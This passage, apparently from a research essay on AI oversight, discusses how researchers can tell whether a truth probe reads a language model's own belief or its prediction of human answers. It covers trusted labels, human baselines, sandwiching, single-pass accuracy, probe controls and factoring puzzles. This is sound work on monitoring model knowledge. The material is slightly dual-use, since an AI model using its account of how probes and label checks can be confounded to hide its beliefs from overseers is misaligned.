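| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| All eight datasets compared | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

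The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items. Given the overall accuracies, this implies that the model was right and most people were wrong on about 28%. That is a useful number of questions for eliminating the public's predicted answer. It is little evidence about specialists' predicted answers, because specialists wrote many of these questions and know the answers.

### No view and the wrong view

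People can fail a question because they have no view or because they are confidently wrong, and a baseline with confidence ratings can distinguish the two. People with no view split roughly evenly between the answers and report low confidence, while most people who share a mistake choose the same wrong answer with high confidence. An even split with high confidence indicates a controversy, in which case the model may have a separate candidate feature for each side.

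The commenter who objected to Burns's confidence test thought shared mistakes were especially likely when people believe they have all the relevant information but have missed something subtle. After Burns replied that the researcher can avoid such questions, the commenter accepted that the strategy might "just work".

Avoiding questions that people answer confidently but wrongly makes sense if confidence is the only evidence, but with trusted labels these questions are the most valuable. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. If the predicted human answer gives that same answer a probability of 0.5, one label provides on average 0.71 bits of evidence for the model's belief over the human one. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.1, one label provides 2.9 bits, about four times as much.

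Good questions that people get wrong are harder to find than questions on which they have no view. Most people who haven't met the birthday puzzle think a random group of 23 people probably has no shared birthdays, though the chance that at least two people share one is 50.7%. But the puzzle is so famous that a model may predict that anyone writing about it will know the answer. If the mistake is obscure, the model may instead have learned the wrong answer from people. Questions on which people have no view are therefore a more dependable basis for the set, and researchers can add confirmed human mistakes wherever they find them.

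### Specialists who can rule out an answer

People who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some wrong answers. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient can often tell that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such knowledge to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

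Each of the K options belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives the answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Among the questions with a "no", let q be the share on which the model chose something other than the excluded option. A wrong answer falls on the excluded option one time in K − 1, so 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), where A is the model's accuracy. Rearranging gives

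A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Because an exclusion gives less information than a full answer, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. In this example, it takes 3.9 times as many.

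Yin and colleagues tested the method by using known answers to simulate the specialists. On questions from medical licensing exams, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.67% for GPT-5-nano, compared with 92.66% from the full set of answers. The method did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries. Exclusions gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. The experiments don't measure how often real specialists exclude the right answer.

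When people rule out answer options, their judgements aren't trusted labels, but they can affect what a human baseline shows. Suppose four specialists can each judge a different one of a question's four options. None of them may be able to answer the question alone, but together they can, because ruling out three options leaves only the correct one. Ruling out two wrong options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. A baseline should therefore record which options people can rule out. The researcher can then build a two-option question from the correct answer and a wrong answer that nobody ruled out.

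### Sandwiching

Some research on supervising capable models deliberately uses questions that experts can answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then check the results against their own answers.

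Bowman and colleagues ran an early version on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using its existing answers instead of live experts. People alone answered 57% of the questions correctly, the model alone answered at best 66%, and people who could talk to the model answered 75%. Experts were estimated to score 90%. Because experts know the answers, researchers can't use such questions to distinguish what the model believes from what it predicts an expert would say. They can still use them to rehearse, by checking whether a few labels are enough to distinguish an expert-level candidate from one that tracks the public.

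Bowman and colleagues dropped the best of the five participants on each task, because a person who outperforms the model violates the assumptions of sandwiching. On MMLU, the dropped participant scored 84%, and including them would have raised average human accuracy from 57% to 63%. On the timed story questions, the dropped participant scored 89%, and including them would have raised the average from 49% to 57%. Someone trying to show that people can't answer a question should keep such participants in the sample, since they are the best evidence against the claim.

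### People can learn the answer

A human baseline can go out of date, even at the highest level of skill. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess system AlphaZero for ideas that strong players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to players. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, without human games. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, and this turned out to be the only way to keep its advantage.

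In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, researchers took two versions of AlphaZero 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61% of the points, and selected positions where the two disagreed about the best move. From these positions they extracted concepts, which are directions in the network's activations that distinguish AlphaZero's chosen line of play from inferior ones. They then checked whether an earlier version of the network could learn each concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. Finally, they kept a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

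Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. The sample is small, and if each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. The players were also scored on how often they chose AlphaZero's moves, which may not always be the best ones.

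The same could happen to any deciding question once people study the model's answer. A model predicts what people would say from text written before its training ended, so after people learn the answer, a question can still be useful for an old model but not for a newer one. Researchers should therefore date each baseline and collect a new prediction from every new model.

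## Showing that the model knows the answer

A language model can work out an answer it didn't have when it read the question, just as a person can work out 47 × 83 on paper. Current language models pass each token (a word or word fragment) through a fixed number of layers, which limits what they can work out in one pass. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the model can build on what it has already written. A hard problem may take thousands of words, and a model with tools may write a program instead, to factor a large number, for example. A truth probe usually reads one pass over a finished statement, before any of that work, so it can find a conclusion about the statement only if the model reaches one within those layers by the last token. A model that scores 95% on a set of puzzles with reasoning may therefore have a belief near 0.5 about every one of them when the probe reads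 it.

The statement also contains a proposed answer, which can make the task easier. A model that can't solve an equation in a single pass may still recognise a correct solution. A test of the model's knowledge should therefore give it the same text as the probe gets and have it answer without reasoning first.

### Direct answers

The easiest test is to ask for a single-pass answer and compare it with the trusted label, but the researcher has to rule out hidden reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of measurements from September 2026 ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning), told OpenAI's model to output the final answer as its first token and confirmed that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens.

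If the model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%, so it clearly had access to relevant information. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because it may have the right answer but output the one people expect.

Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly is risky. If the model's output follows the predicted human answer, this filter removes the most valuable questions, the ones people get wrong. It also keeps questions that the model guessed correctly. A model that knows 200 of 1,000 yes/no answers and guesses the rest will get about 600 right, 400 of them by luck. A better method is to keep the questions on which the model is confident and gives the same answer under several wordings, then use the labels to measure its accuracy on that whole group.

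The model may also remember a published solution. One sign of this is that its accuracy doesn't fall as the problems get harder. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, got 80–90% on some well-known collections of competition problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty. A remembered answer is still knowledge, but when the answer is published, a correct response doesn't rule out that the model is giving the answer it predicts specialists would give.

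Asking for a probability gives more information than asking for "Yes" or "No", provided the number reflects something stable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether it does, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, 16 prompts asked about the same unknown in different ways. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder used some of the responses to infer the model's degree of belief in each case, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other responses.

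For the most capable models, these predictions ordered cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing a second number per case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their stated probabilities summarized their behavior less well.

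That is a good reason to trust a strong model's stated probability as a measure of whatever guides its outputs. But the experiments covered only outputs, and a model that always acted on its prediction of human opinion could be just as consistent.

### How much fits into a single pass

Researchers often measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, after a correction for guessing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's horizon for single-pass answers is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and plausibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

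The range is wide because the 31 short-answer benchmarks contained too few long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on several of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the real data alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, each with an assumed score of zero, reduced the horizon to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy to show any variation gave 9 minutes. One commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks because the assumption behind them changes the result so much. It seems reasonable to assume that the model would fail at tasks lasting days, but the exact horizon depends on how many such tasks are added.

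The results for individual benchmarks are more useful to someone choosing questions.

| Task | Astra's single-pass accuracy | 50% horizon in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Hashing | 20% | 1.5 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crossword clues | 24% | 28 seconds |
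| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% | 15 seconds |

A model may be able to do a task that takes a person 15 minutes in one field but not a task that takes one minute in another, so a researcher has to measure each type of question separately.

The growth has been fast. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of essentially the same competition problems without reasoning. When each problem was repeated five times, it solved about half of those estimated to take a good school competitor three or four minutes. Astra's 24 minutes, less than a year later, is roughly seven times as long, though the prompts and fitting methods differed and a simpler estimate for Astra gives 15 minutes.

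Models have improved similarly on questions that require several facts in sequence. To name the element whose atomic number equals the number of keys on a piano, a model has to recall that a piano has 88 keys and then that element 88 is radium. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts in a single pass, although they sometimes combined an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. On two-step questions made entirely of real facts, GPT-4 was right about 10% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, 60%. Astra can answer some questions with four or five steps but fails on others that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. This is another reason not to read the 15–40 minutes as a general limit.

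Part of Astra's improvement may come from running its activations through the same layers more than once, as it does according to press reports. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that this adds hidden computation before the next token, as extra layers or a larger model would. If the reports are right, anyone probing Astra has to choose which repetition to read as well as which layer.

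In the few seconds that a single pass might take, a person can recall a fact or do a small sum. With pen and paper and 15 to 40 minutes, the same person could solve a school competition problem. Single-pass ability of this kind therefore doesn't exceed what people can do with enough time, but it far exceeds what they can do if they read a problem statement and immediately write down an answer. These questions can therefore eliminate only the predicted answer of someone who responds immediately.

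Even tasks at the 50% horizon are good enough for this. If the model knows half the answers and guesses the rest, it will be right on 75% of yes/no questions. When the predicted human answer is right on 50%, the earlier formula gives about 38 random labels. At the 80% horizon, which for Astra is only about a minute and a half, the model would be right on 90% and 12 labels would do. (Both figures assume that judging a proposed answer is as hard for the model as producing one. If judging is easier, fewer labels are enough.)

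### Correct answers in the prompt

A model that outputs what people expect may answer more accurately if the prompt makes correct answers the likely continuation. Burns's third hypothesis relies on this effect, though he acknowledged that it might require small changes to the model's training. To test it, the researcher writes a prompt with several very hard questions and their trusted labels, followed by a new question.

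A rough calculation shows how many examples this might take. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the text coming from a writer who knows the answers. Suppose also that such a writer is right 95% of the time and an ordinary writer is right half the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the writer who knows the answers by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so 11 examples bring the odds to about even and 18 bring them to about 99 to 1. If ordinary writers are right only 10% of the time on the example questions, each correct answer multiplies the odds by 9.5, so four examples are enough to reach even odds and six are enough to reach 99 to 1. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, but it suggests that a handful of examples may be too few and that the best examples are questions people often get wrong.

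Examples also show the model what format to use and how often the answer is "Yes". To separate these effects, the researcher can balance the answers and repeat the test with the same questions but shuffled answers. If accuracy on new questions rises as much as it did with the correct answers, the improvement came from something other than the truth of the answers.

A third version uses the answers that most people would give. If the model's next answers change from correct ones to popular ones, that is strong evidence that it knows both. If nothing changes, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may not have picked up the difference from the examples.

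Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the examples. Astra solved 77% of the competition problems when it answered immediately, and 12 percentage points more when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 500. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem, but each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. However, adding ten numbers lowered its score on a set of questions about strategic scheming by 14 points. Researchers should use the same prompt to test the model and to collect activations for the probe.

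### Fine-tuning on trusted labels

The researcher fine-tunes the model on some of the trusted labels, adjusting its weights so that correct answers become more likely, and then tests it on questions it hasn't seen. Fine-tuning can overcome a trained habit of giving the expected answer even when examples in a prompt can't.

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. Fifty yes/no labels carry at most 50 bits of information, far too little to teach a model a difficult skill. If they raise accuracy on new questions from 55% to 90%, the model almost certainly had the ability already. The same rise after 50,000 labels could come from learning. So it helps to plot accuracy against the number of labels. An early jump followed by a plateau suggests existing knowledge, while a slow climb suggests that the model is learning the task.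 It also helps to fine-tune a weaker model on the same labels for comparison, because whatever it gains can't have required the stronger model's knowledge.

The training and test questions mustn't share answers or recognisable templates, or the model can pass by copying. A model that fails may still have known the answer before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can damage existing knowledge. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which used invented facts, also suggests that information added in fine-tuning may be harder for a model to use than information from its original training.

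Successful fine-tuning is evidence about the original model, but it also changes the activations, so a probe fitted beforehand may no longer work. The researcher should either compare the candidates using the original weights or repeat the whole search on the fine-tuned ones.

### Probes fitted to trusted labels

Within a single pass, the remaining possibility is that the activations contain the information but none of these methods gets it into the output. A researcher can test this by fitting a probe to the activations for some labelled statements and measuring its accuracy on others.

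A high score shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels, but the model may not have worked out the answer, because the probe may have computed the last step. Suppose the question is whether two playing cards have the same colour, and the activations contain only one number for each card, +1 for red and −1 for black. The model hasn't compared the cards. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, but a neural network with two hidden units can get all four. A perfect score from the network would therefore show only that the model had identified each card's colour, while a perfect score from a linear probe would show that the activations contained the result of the comparison.

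The main reason to keep probes small is that if a large probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the researcher can't tell whether the model represents the answer in a complicated way or the probe computed it. However, a small probe may miss an answer that the model does represent.

Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, so even a linear probe can typically fit any labels on up to 4,097 statements, including labels chosen by coin toss. Its accuracy on the statements used to fit it is therefore no evidence that the model knows the answers.

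Random labels can show whether a probe could score well on the test set just by recognising the questions. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of each of 200 questions, divides the 2,000 statements at random into a fitting set and a test set, and replaces the true labels with coin tosses, one per question. A probe that recognises the questions could still score close to 100% on the test set, because it has seen other versions of each one. Its score with the true labels might also reflect only this recognition. If all ten versions of a question go into the same set, the random-label score should drop to about 50%.

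Another control is to run the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy's activations still depend on the words in the statement, so a probe can pick up on cues such as true statements being longer on average. If the probe scores 70% on the untrained copy and 74% on the trained model, most of its success comes from cues in the text. I would also test a small trained model that can't answer the questions. This comparison is stricter because such a model represents grammar and subject matter but not the answers.

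Even if a probe fitted directly to trusted labels passes these controls, a list of candidates is still needed, mainly because checkable questions are an unusual sample. A fitted probe may learn something specific to them, such as whether a calculation is correct, and fail on the uncheckable questions people care about. Fitting thousands of weights also takes far more labels than choosing from a short list. The fitted probe is best used to test whether the model has the knowledge, with its labels kept separate from those used to choose between the candidates.

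### Knowledge that models hold and don't output

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025), the most careful study of this kind, found that models hold more knowledge than they output. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and defines the model's knowledge of the fact under a given scoring method as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations ranks the answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities.

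They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model compare every answer with the correct one. The internal score came from a linear probe, which they trained on a different set of questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to recognise correctness without learning the test facts. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

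The probe ranked answers better in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer came closest to the probe and always did better than scoring it by how likely the model was to generate it.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the six distinct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by the probability of generating it, in five by the judgement of "True", and in all eight by the probe.

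The probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses". A threshold of 0.5 for "true" would therefore have suggested that the model represented every answer as false. For a deciding question, comparing the scores of a correct and an incorrect statement is safer than relying on a threshold.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Favouring answers the model finds likely would not easily explain this result. The probe could have learned to do that, because its correct training examples were the model's first choices and its wrong ones came from more random sampling. But it would then have given low ranks to correct answers the model never generated.

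The 40% is less certain. The probe was trained on examples from about 2,000 questions, while the output scores used no training examples, so some of the gap may come from the probe learning what counts as a correct answer in this task. Fine-tuning the model to judge answers on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison. Larger models may also behave differently, but Gekhman and colleagues left them out because they required too much compute. The study is evidence that a model that fails to answer a question directly may still encode the answer. Because all the facts came from Wikidata, a public database, it doesn't show that models have hidden knowledge that people lack.

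### Whether the truth will be simple to read

Christiano doubted that success on human knowledge would carry over to claims that the model understands and people don't. In a comment on Burns's post, he accepted the prediction about correct answers in the prompt and agreed that the model would in some sense have to represent which answers were correct. But he saw much less reason to expect a simple representation of truth for claims beyond human understanding. A feature for truths that no author knows has fewer uses than one for "people would call this true", which is useful throughout human text.

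Christiano thought the key question was whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode from the activations than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss". If truth is a direction in activation space, decoding it is far simpler than almost any way of cheating, and methods should find it with or without labels. But if decoding it requires a complicated translation, a simple probe will find something else.

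Burns replied that he expected truth in future models to resemble sentiment in current ones, which linear probes can read easily, and asked what made the two different. He gave his hypothesis about a 75–80% chance of being right. Most of that probability came from a clause allowing for small changes, such as a suitable prompt or an adjustment to training, if the model didn't represent truth simply by default. Christiano had given it better than even odds, at least for some time past human level, which Burns guessed meant about 60%. They disagreed more about how much the existing experiments had shown than about the odds, though Burns accepted that his results were little evidence about superhuman questions.

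He had a related worry that a model might have superhuman knowledge but never connect it to sentences. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a superhuman grasp of Go, but no part of it represents whether an English sentence about a position is true.

Part of the dispute disappears for questions that pass the direct test. When a model outputs "Yes" or "No" as its next token, its last step is to compare two weighted sums of the final activations. If those outputs are right 90% of the time, a linear probe on those activations can match that accuracy by using the difference between the two sets of weights. Christiano's doubt therefore matters most for knowledge that doesn't reach the output, and for other statements that nobody has asked the model to judge.

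A researcher could test the remaining disagreement between Burns and Christiano by fitting a linear probe to one kind of question that people can't answer, then testing it on another kind where fine-tuning has shown that the model knows the answers. High accuracy would support Burns. If fine-tuning got 90% and the probe got 55%, Christiano's doubt would look justified.

### Reading activations after reasoning

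Many of the questions that people find hardest also take the model a long time. The researcher can let the model reason first, add the statement after the reasoning, and read the activations at the statement. The model can then use its own conclusions, so this may work for questions it could not answer in a single forward pass.

The reasoning contributes information to the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut models' reasoning off at different points and asked for an answer. Accuracy rose with more of the reasoning included, mainly because of the relevant content in the text. Its length and general style explained little of the increase.

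A model's answer can depend on which reasoning it happens to write, though. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A researcher should therefore sample several pieces of reasoning per question and keep the questions where they lead to the same answer.

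A more serious problem is that the text now contains the conclusion. A probe that tracks whether the text above concludes "Yes" will match the trusted label whenever the reasoning is right. Cutting the reasoning off before its final sentence helps a little, but the conclusion is often obvious by then.

The model's reasoning may also change the predicted human answer. A person who read a clear derivation would accept its result, so the feature that predicts what people would say can shift to the correct answer along with the model's belief. If it does, the label no longer separates the two candidates.

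One approach is to give the model reasoning that contains a mistake it can detect but people would miss. The predicted human answer should then be wrong, while the model should still believe the right one. This works only if the mistake doesn't mislead the model, which the researcher has to check first. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, stronger models that continued from a weaker model's faulty reasoning often recovered, but when they had to answer immediately, they often gave the weaker model's wrong answer.

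Meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, avoids the problem because it gives a simulated reader no argument to accept. It helps less than real reasoning, though, and how much it helps depends on the task. On hashing, the 500 numbers added only 4 points to Astra's score.

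## Computation puzzles between trivial and hopeless

Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, publish the product and keep the primes secret. Recovering the primes from the product is called factoring, and nobody can do it if the primes are large enough. But checking a proposed factor takes a single division, as Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* explains. Such problems seem ideal for a researcher who needs trusted labels, because the researcher knows the answer before writing the question, so the label is exact and takes no extra work. A new pair of large random primes also gives a question that is almost certainly not in any training data.

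However, a model cannot name the factors of a product of two 300-digit primes just by reading it, and it cannot predict the first bit of a hash that way either. Any useful puzzles would be easier than these but still too hard for people, and researchers would have to find them by measurement.

### Shown factors and hidden factors

Checking that 8633 = 89 × 97 requires only a multiplication, but checking that the smaller prime factor of 8633 ends in 9 requires factoring, because that statement doesn't give the factors.

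Some false statements of the first type are too easy to reject. "8633 = 83 × 97" is obviously wrong, because 3 × 7 = 21 and the product would have to end in 1. "8633 = 79 × 107" is better because the real product, 8453, also ends in 3 and leaves the same remainder as 8633 when divided by 9, so two common quick checks don't reveal the error. Statements that show larger factors may still be useful, since a model might verify in a single pass a product that a person can't verify at sight. But they test multiplication, which a person can also do on paper.

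For the second type, the last digit of the product doesn't help, because every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the smaller factor could end in any of these whatever the product ends in. A guess is therefore right about 25% of the time. Asking whether the smaller factor ends in 7 or 9 makes it a yes/no question, so a guess is right about half the time.

### From four digits to hundreds

The simplest way to factor a number is trial division, which means trying the primes in order until one divides it. For 8633 this takes 24 divisions, or 12 minutes at half a minute each. A person who notices that 8633 is 16 less than 93² = 8649 can factor it much faster, because 8633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97. The fastest factoring programs extend this idea by searching for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number, which often reveals a factor.

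Hermann Stamm-Wilbrandt timed such programs on a home computer with a six-core processor. Factoring a 59-digit number took one second, a 79-digit number 70 seconds, and a 100-digit number less than 8 minutes. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which runs entirely on graphics processors (GPUs), factored the same 100-digit number in 51 seconds on one data-centre GPU.

| Digits in the product | A person using trial division | A single pass (expected) | A program |
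|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 25 divisions, 12 minutes | possible | under a second |
| 8 | up to 1,229 divisions, 10 hours | doubtful | under a second |
| 20 | up to 455 million divisions, over 400 years | chance | under a second |
| 100 | impossible | chance | 8 minutes at home, 51 seconds on a fast GPU |
| 250 | impossible | chance | months on thousands of computers (2020) |
| 270 | impossible | chance | ten days on about 1,100 GPUs (2026) |
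| 617 | impossible | chance | out of reach |

The single-pass column is a forecast. A model can try several divisors in parallel, but its layers can't test 455 million of them in a single pass. Only the forecasts in the first two rows are uncertain enough to be worth measuring.

Another problem with the first row is that a model could have memorised all the products. The 21 two-digit primes give only 210 products of two different primes, the largest being 8633. Three-digit primes give 10,153 and four-digit primes about 562,000, so the supply of fresh questions grows quickly with the length of the primes.

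The number of digits in the product is also a rather poor measure of difficulty, because trial division takes only four steps on a 20-digit number whose smallest factor is 7. It is better to keep the length of the product fixed and vary the length of the smaller factor. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy could just mean the model has trouble reading long numbers.

*Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau, October 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to certify an algorithm that always finds the smallest prime factor of N in a time that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. This theoretical result doesn't change the table, because the programs people use were already believed to scale that well, although nobody had proved it.

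### What an agent can do with the same number

The 250- and 270-digit numbers in the table belong to a series of challenges from the company RSA, whose encryption method relies on factoring being hard. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020 and was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published on 19 September, gives the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude.

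Early reports disagreed about whether Lu had used AI. Hall, writing the next day, thought he probably hadn't, but mentioned conflicting posts from Devin, Cognition's coding agent. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) later attributed both records to people using AI agents, which adapted existing software to run on idle GPUs. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

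Much larger numbers remain safe. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that a 2048-bit number would take roughly ten billion times as much effort to factor as RSA-260. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported further progress in November, but the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December.

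The agents contributed engineering, and the factoring software found the digits. The smaller factor of RSA-260 ends in 1, and that of RSA-896 ends in 9. Before September, a well-calibrated model would have given "The smaller prime factor of RSA-896 ends in 9" a probability of about 25%, because no single pass could do 30 GPU-years of work. Once the program prints the factor, anyone who reads the output also knows the digit, so the label doesn't separate the model's belief from the predicted human answer either before or after the factoring. A model trained later may remember the digit, but by then it is public knowledge.

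### The difficulty sweep

To find puzzles between these extremes, a researcher can vary the difficulty step by step and test both the model and people at each level.

1. Choose a family of puzzles and a fixed wording, such as "The smaller prime factor of N ends in 7 or 9."
2. Choose one difficulty setting, such as the number of digits in the smaller factor, and five to ten levels of it. Keep everything else the same, including the prompt.
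3. Write a program that generates new puzzles at each level, half of them with a true statement. Testing on 400 puzzles measures accuracy to within about five percentage points.
4. Measure the model's single-pass accuracy at each level.
5. Fit a linear probe to other puzzles from the same level and measure its accuracy on the test puzzles. The labels are free, so the probe can have thousands of them.
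6. Give the test puzzles to people, with a stated time limit and stated tools. Also score simple rules that someone could apply without solving the puzzle.
7. Keep the levels where the model clearly beats both the people and the rules, then confirm the difference on new puzzles.

If the model answers correctly 50% of the time at a given level and the probe is correct 85% of the time, the level may still be useful. If both are correct 50% of the time, the puzzle is probably hopeless for this model.

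A hypothetical family of puzzles shows what a good result would look like. The last column gives the number of labels needed, calculated with the earlier formula by taking single-pass accuracy as the accuracy of the model's belief.

| Level | Model, single pass | Probe | People at sight | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 95% | about 190 |
| 2 | 96% | 96% | 70% | 20 |
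| 3 | 88% | 90% | 52% | 15 |
| 4 | 61% | 63% | 50% | about 220 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | never |

Levels 2 and 3 are worth keeping. The model is more accurate at level 2, but level 3 needs fewer labels because people do much worse there.

In a family with an empty range, the model's accuracy falls along with people's or before it. The model might score 98%, 80%, 60% and 50% on successive levels while people score 99%, 82%, 61% and 50%. Or the model might fail first, since people with 15 minutes and some paper could factor most four-digit numbers even if the model's single-pass answers were no better than guesses. If accuracy drops steeply between two levels, some levels in between are worth testing, because the useful range may be narrow. If there is still no gap, more puzzles of the same kind won't help, and the researcher needs a different family or a more capable model. Giving people less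 time would also open a gap, but it would weaken the claim that people can't answer.

### Shortcuts that look like knowledge

Step 6 includes the simple rules because a model can beat guessing without working out any individual answer. For example, in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small neural networks on two functions that normally require factoring. The first indicates whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. 30 is squarefree, but 12 isn't, because 4 divides it. The second, the Möbius function, is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree. For the others, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, so it is +1 for 8633, which has two prime factors, and −1 for 30, which has three.

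The networks were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with four layers and about ten million parameters. They trained on 1.8 million numbers up to 10 trillion. When numbers are written in ordinary digits, a network can identify squarefree numbers with about 97% accuracy by learning to recognise multiples of 4, 9, 25 and so on. To prevent this, Lowry-Duda gave the networks only the remainders after dividing each number by the first 100 primes. These remainders determine the number, but they don't directly show whether 4 divides it.

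The best network was right about squarefreeness 70.64% of the time, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". That looks like some ability to factor. But a network given only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1%, and Lowry-Duda worked out why. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only 41% of even ones. The rule "odd means squarefree, even means not" is therefore right

0.5 × 0.8105 + 0.5 × 0.5948 = 70.3%

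of the time. The apparent gain of ten points over guessing shrinks to less than half a point over this rule. Someone who knows the rule would do as well as the network, so these questions would hardly distinguish the network's belief from the predicted answer of such a person.

The networks did no better than chance at predicting the sign of the Möbius function. Lowry-Duda set a challenge to build a model that tells +1 from −1 more than 51% of the time, using inputs a computer can calculate quickly. Even 51% accuracy would be too close to guessing to be useful here.

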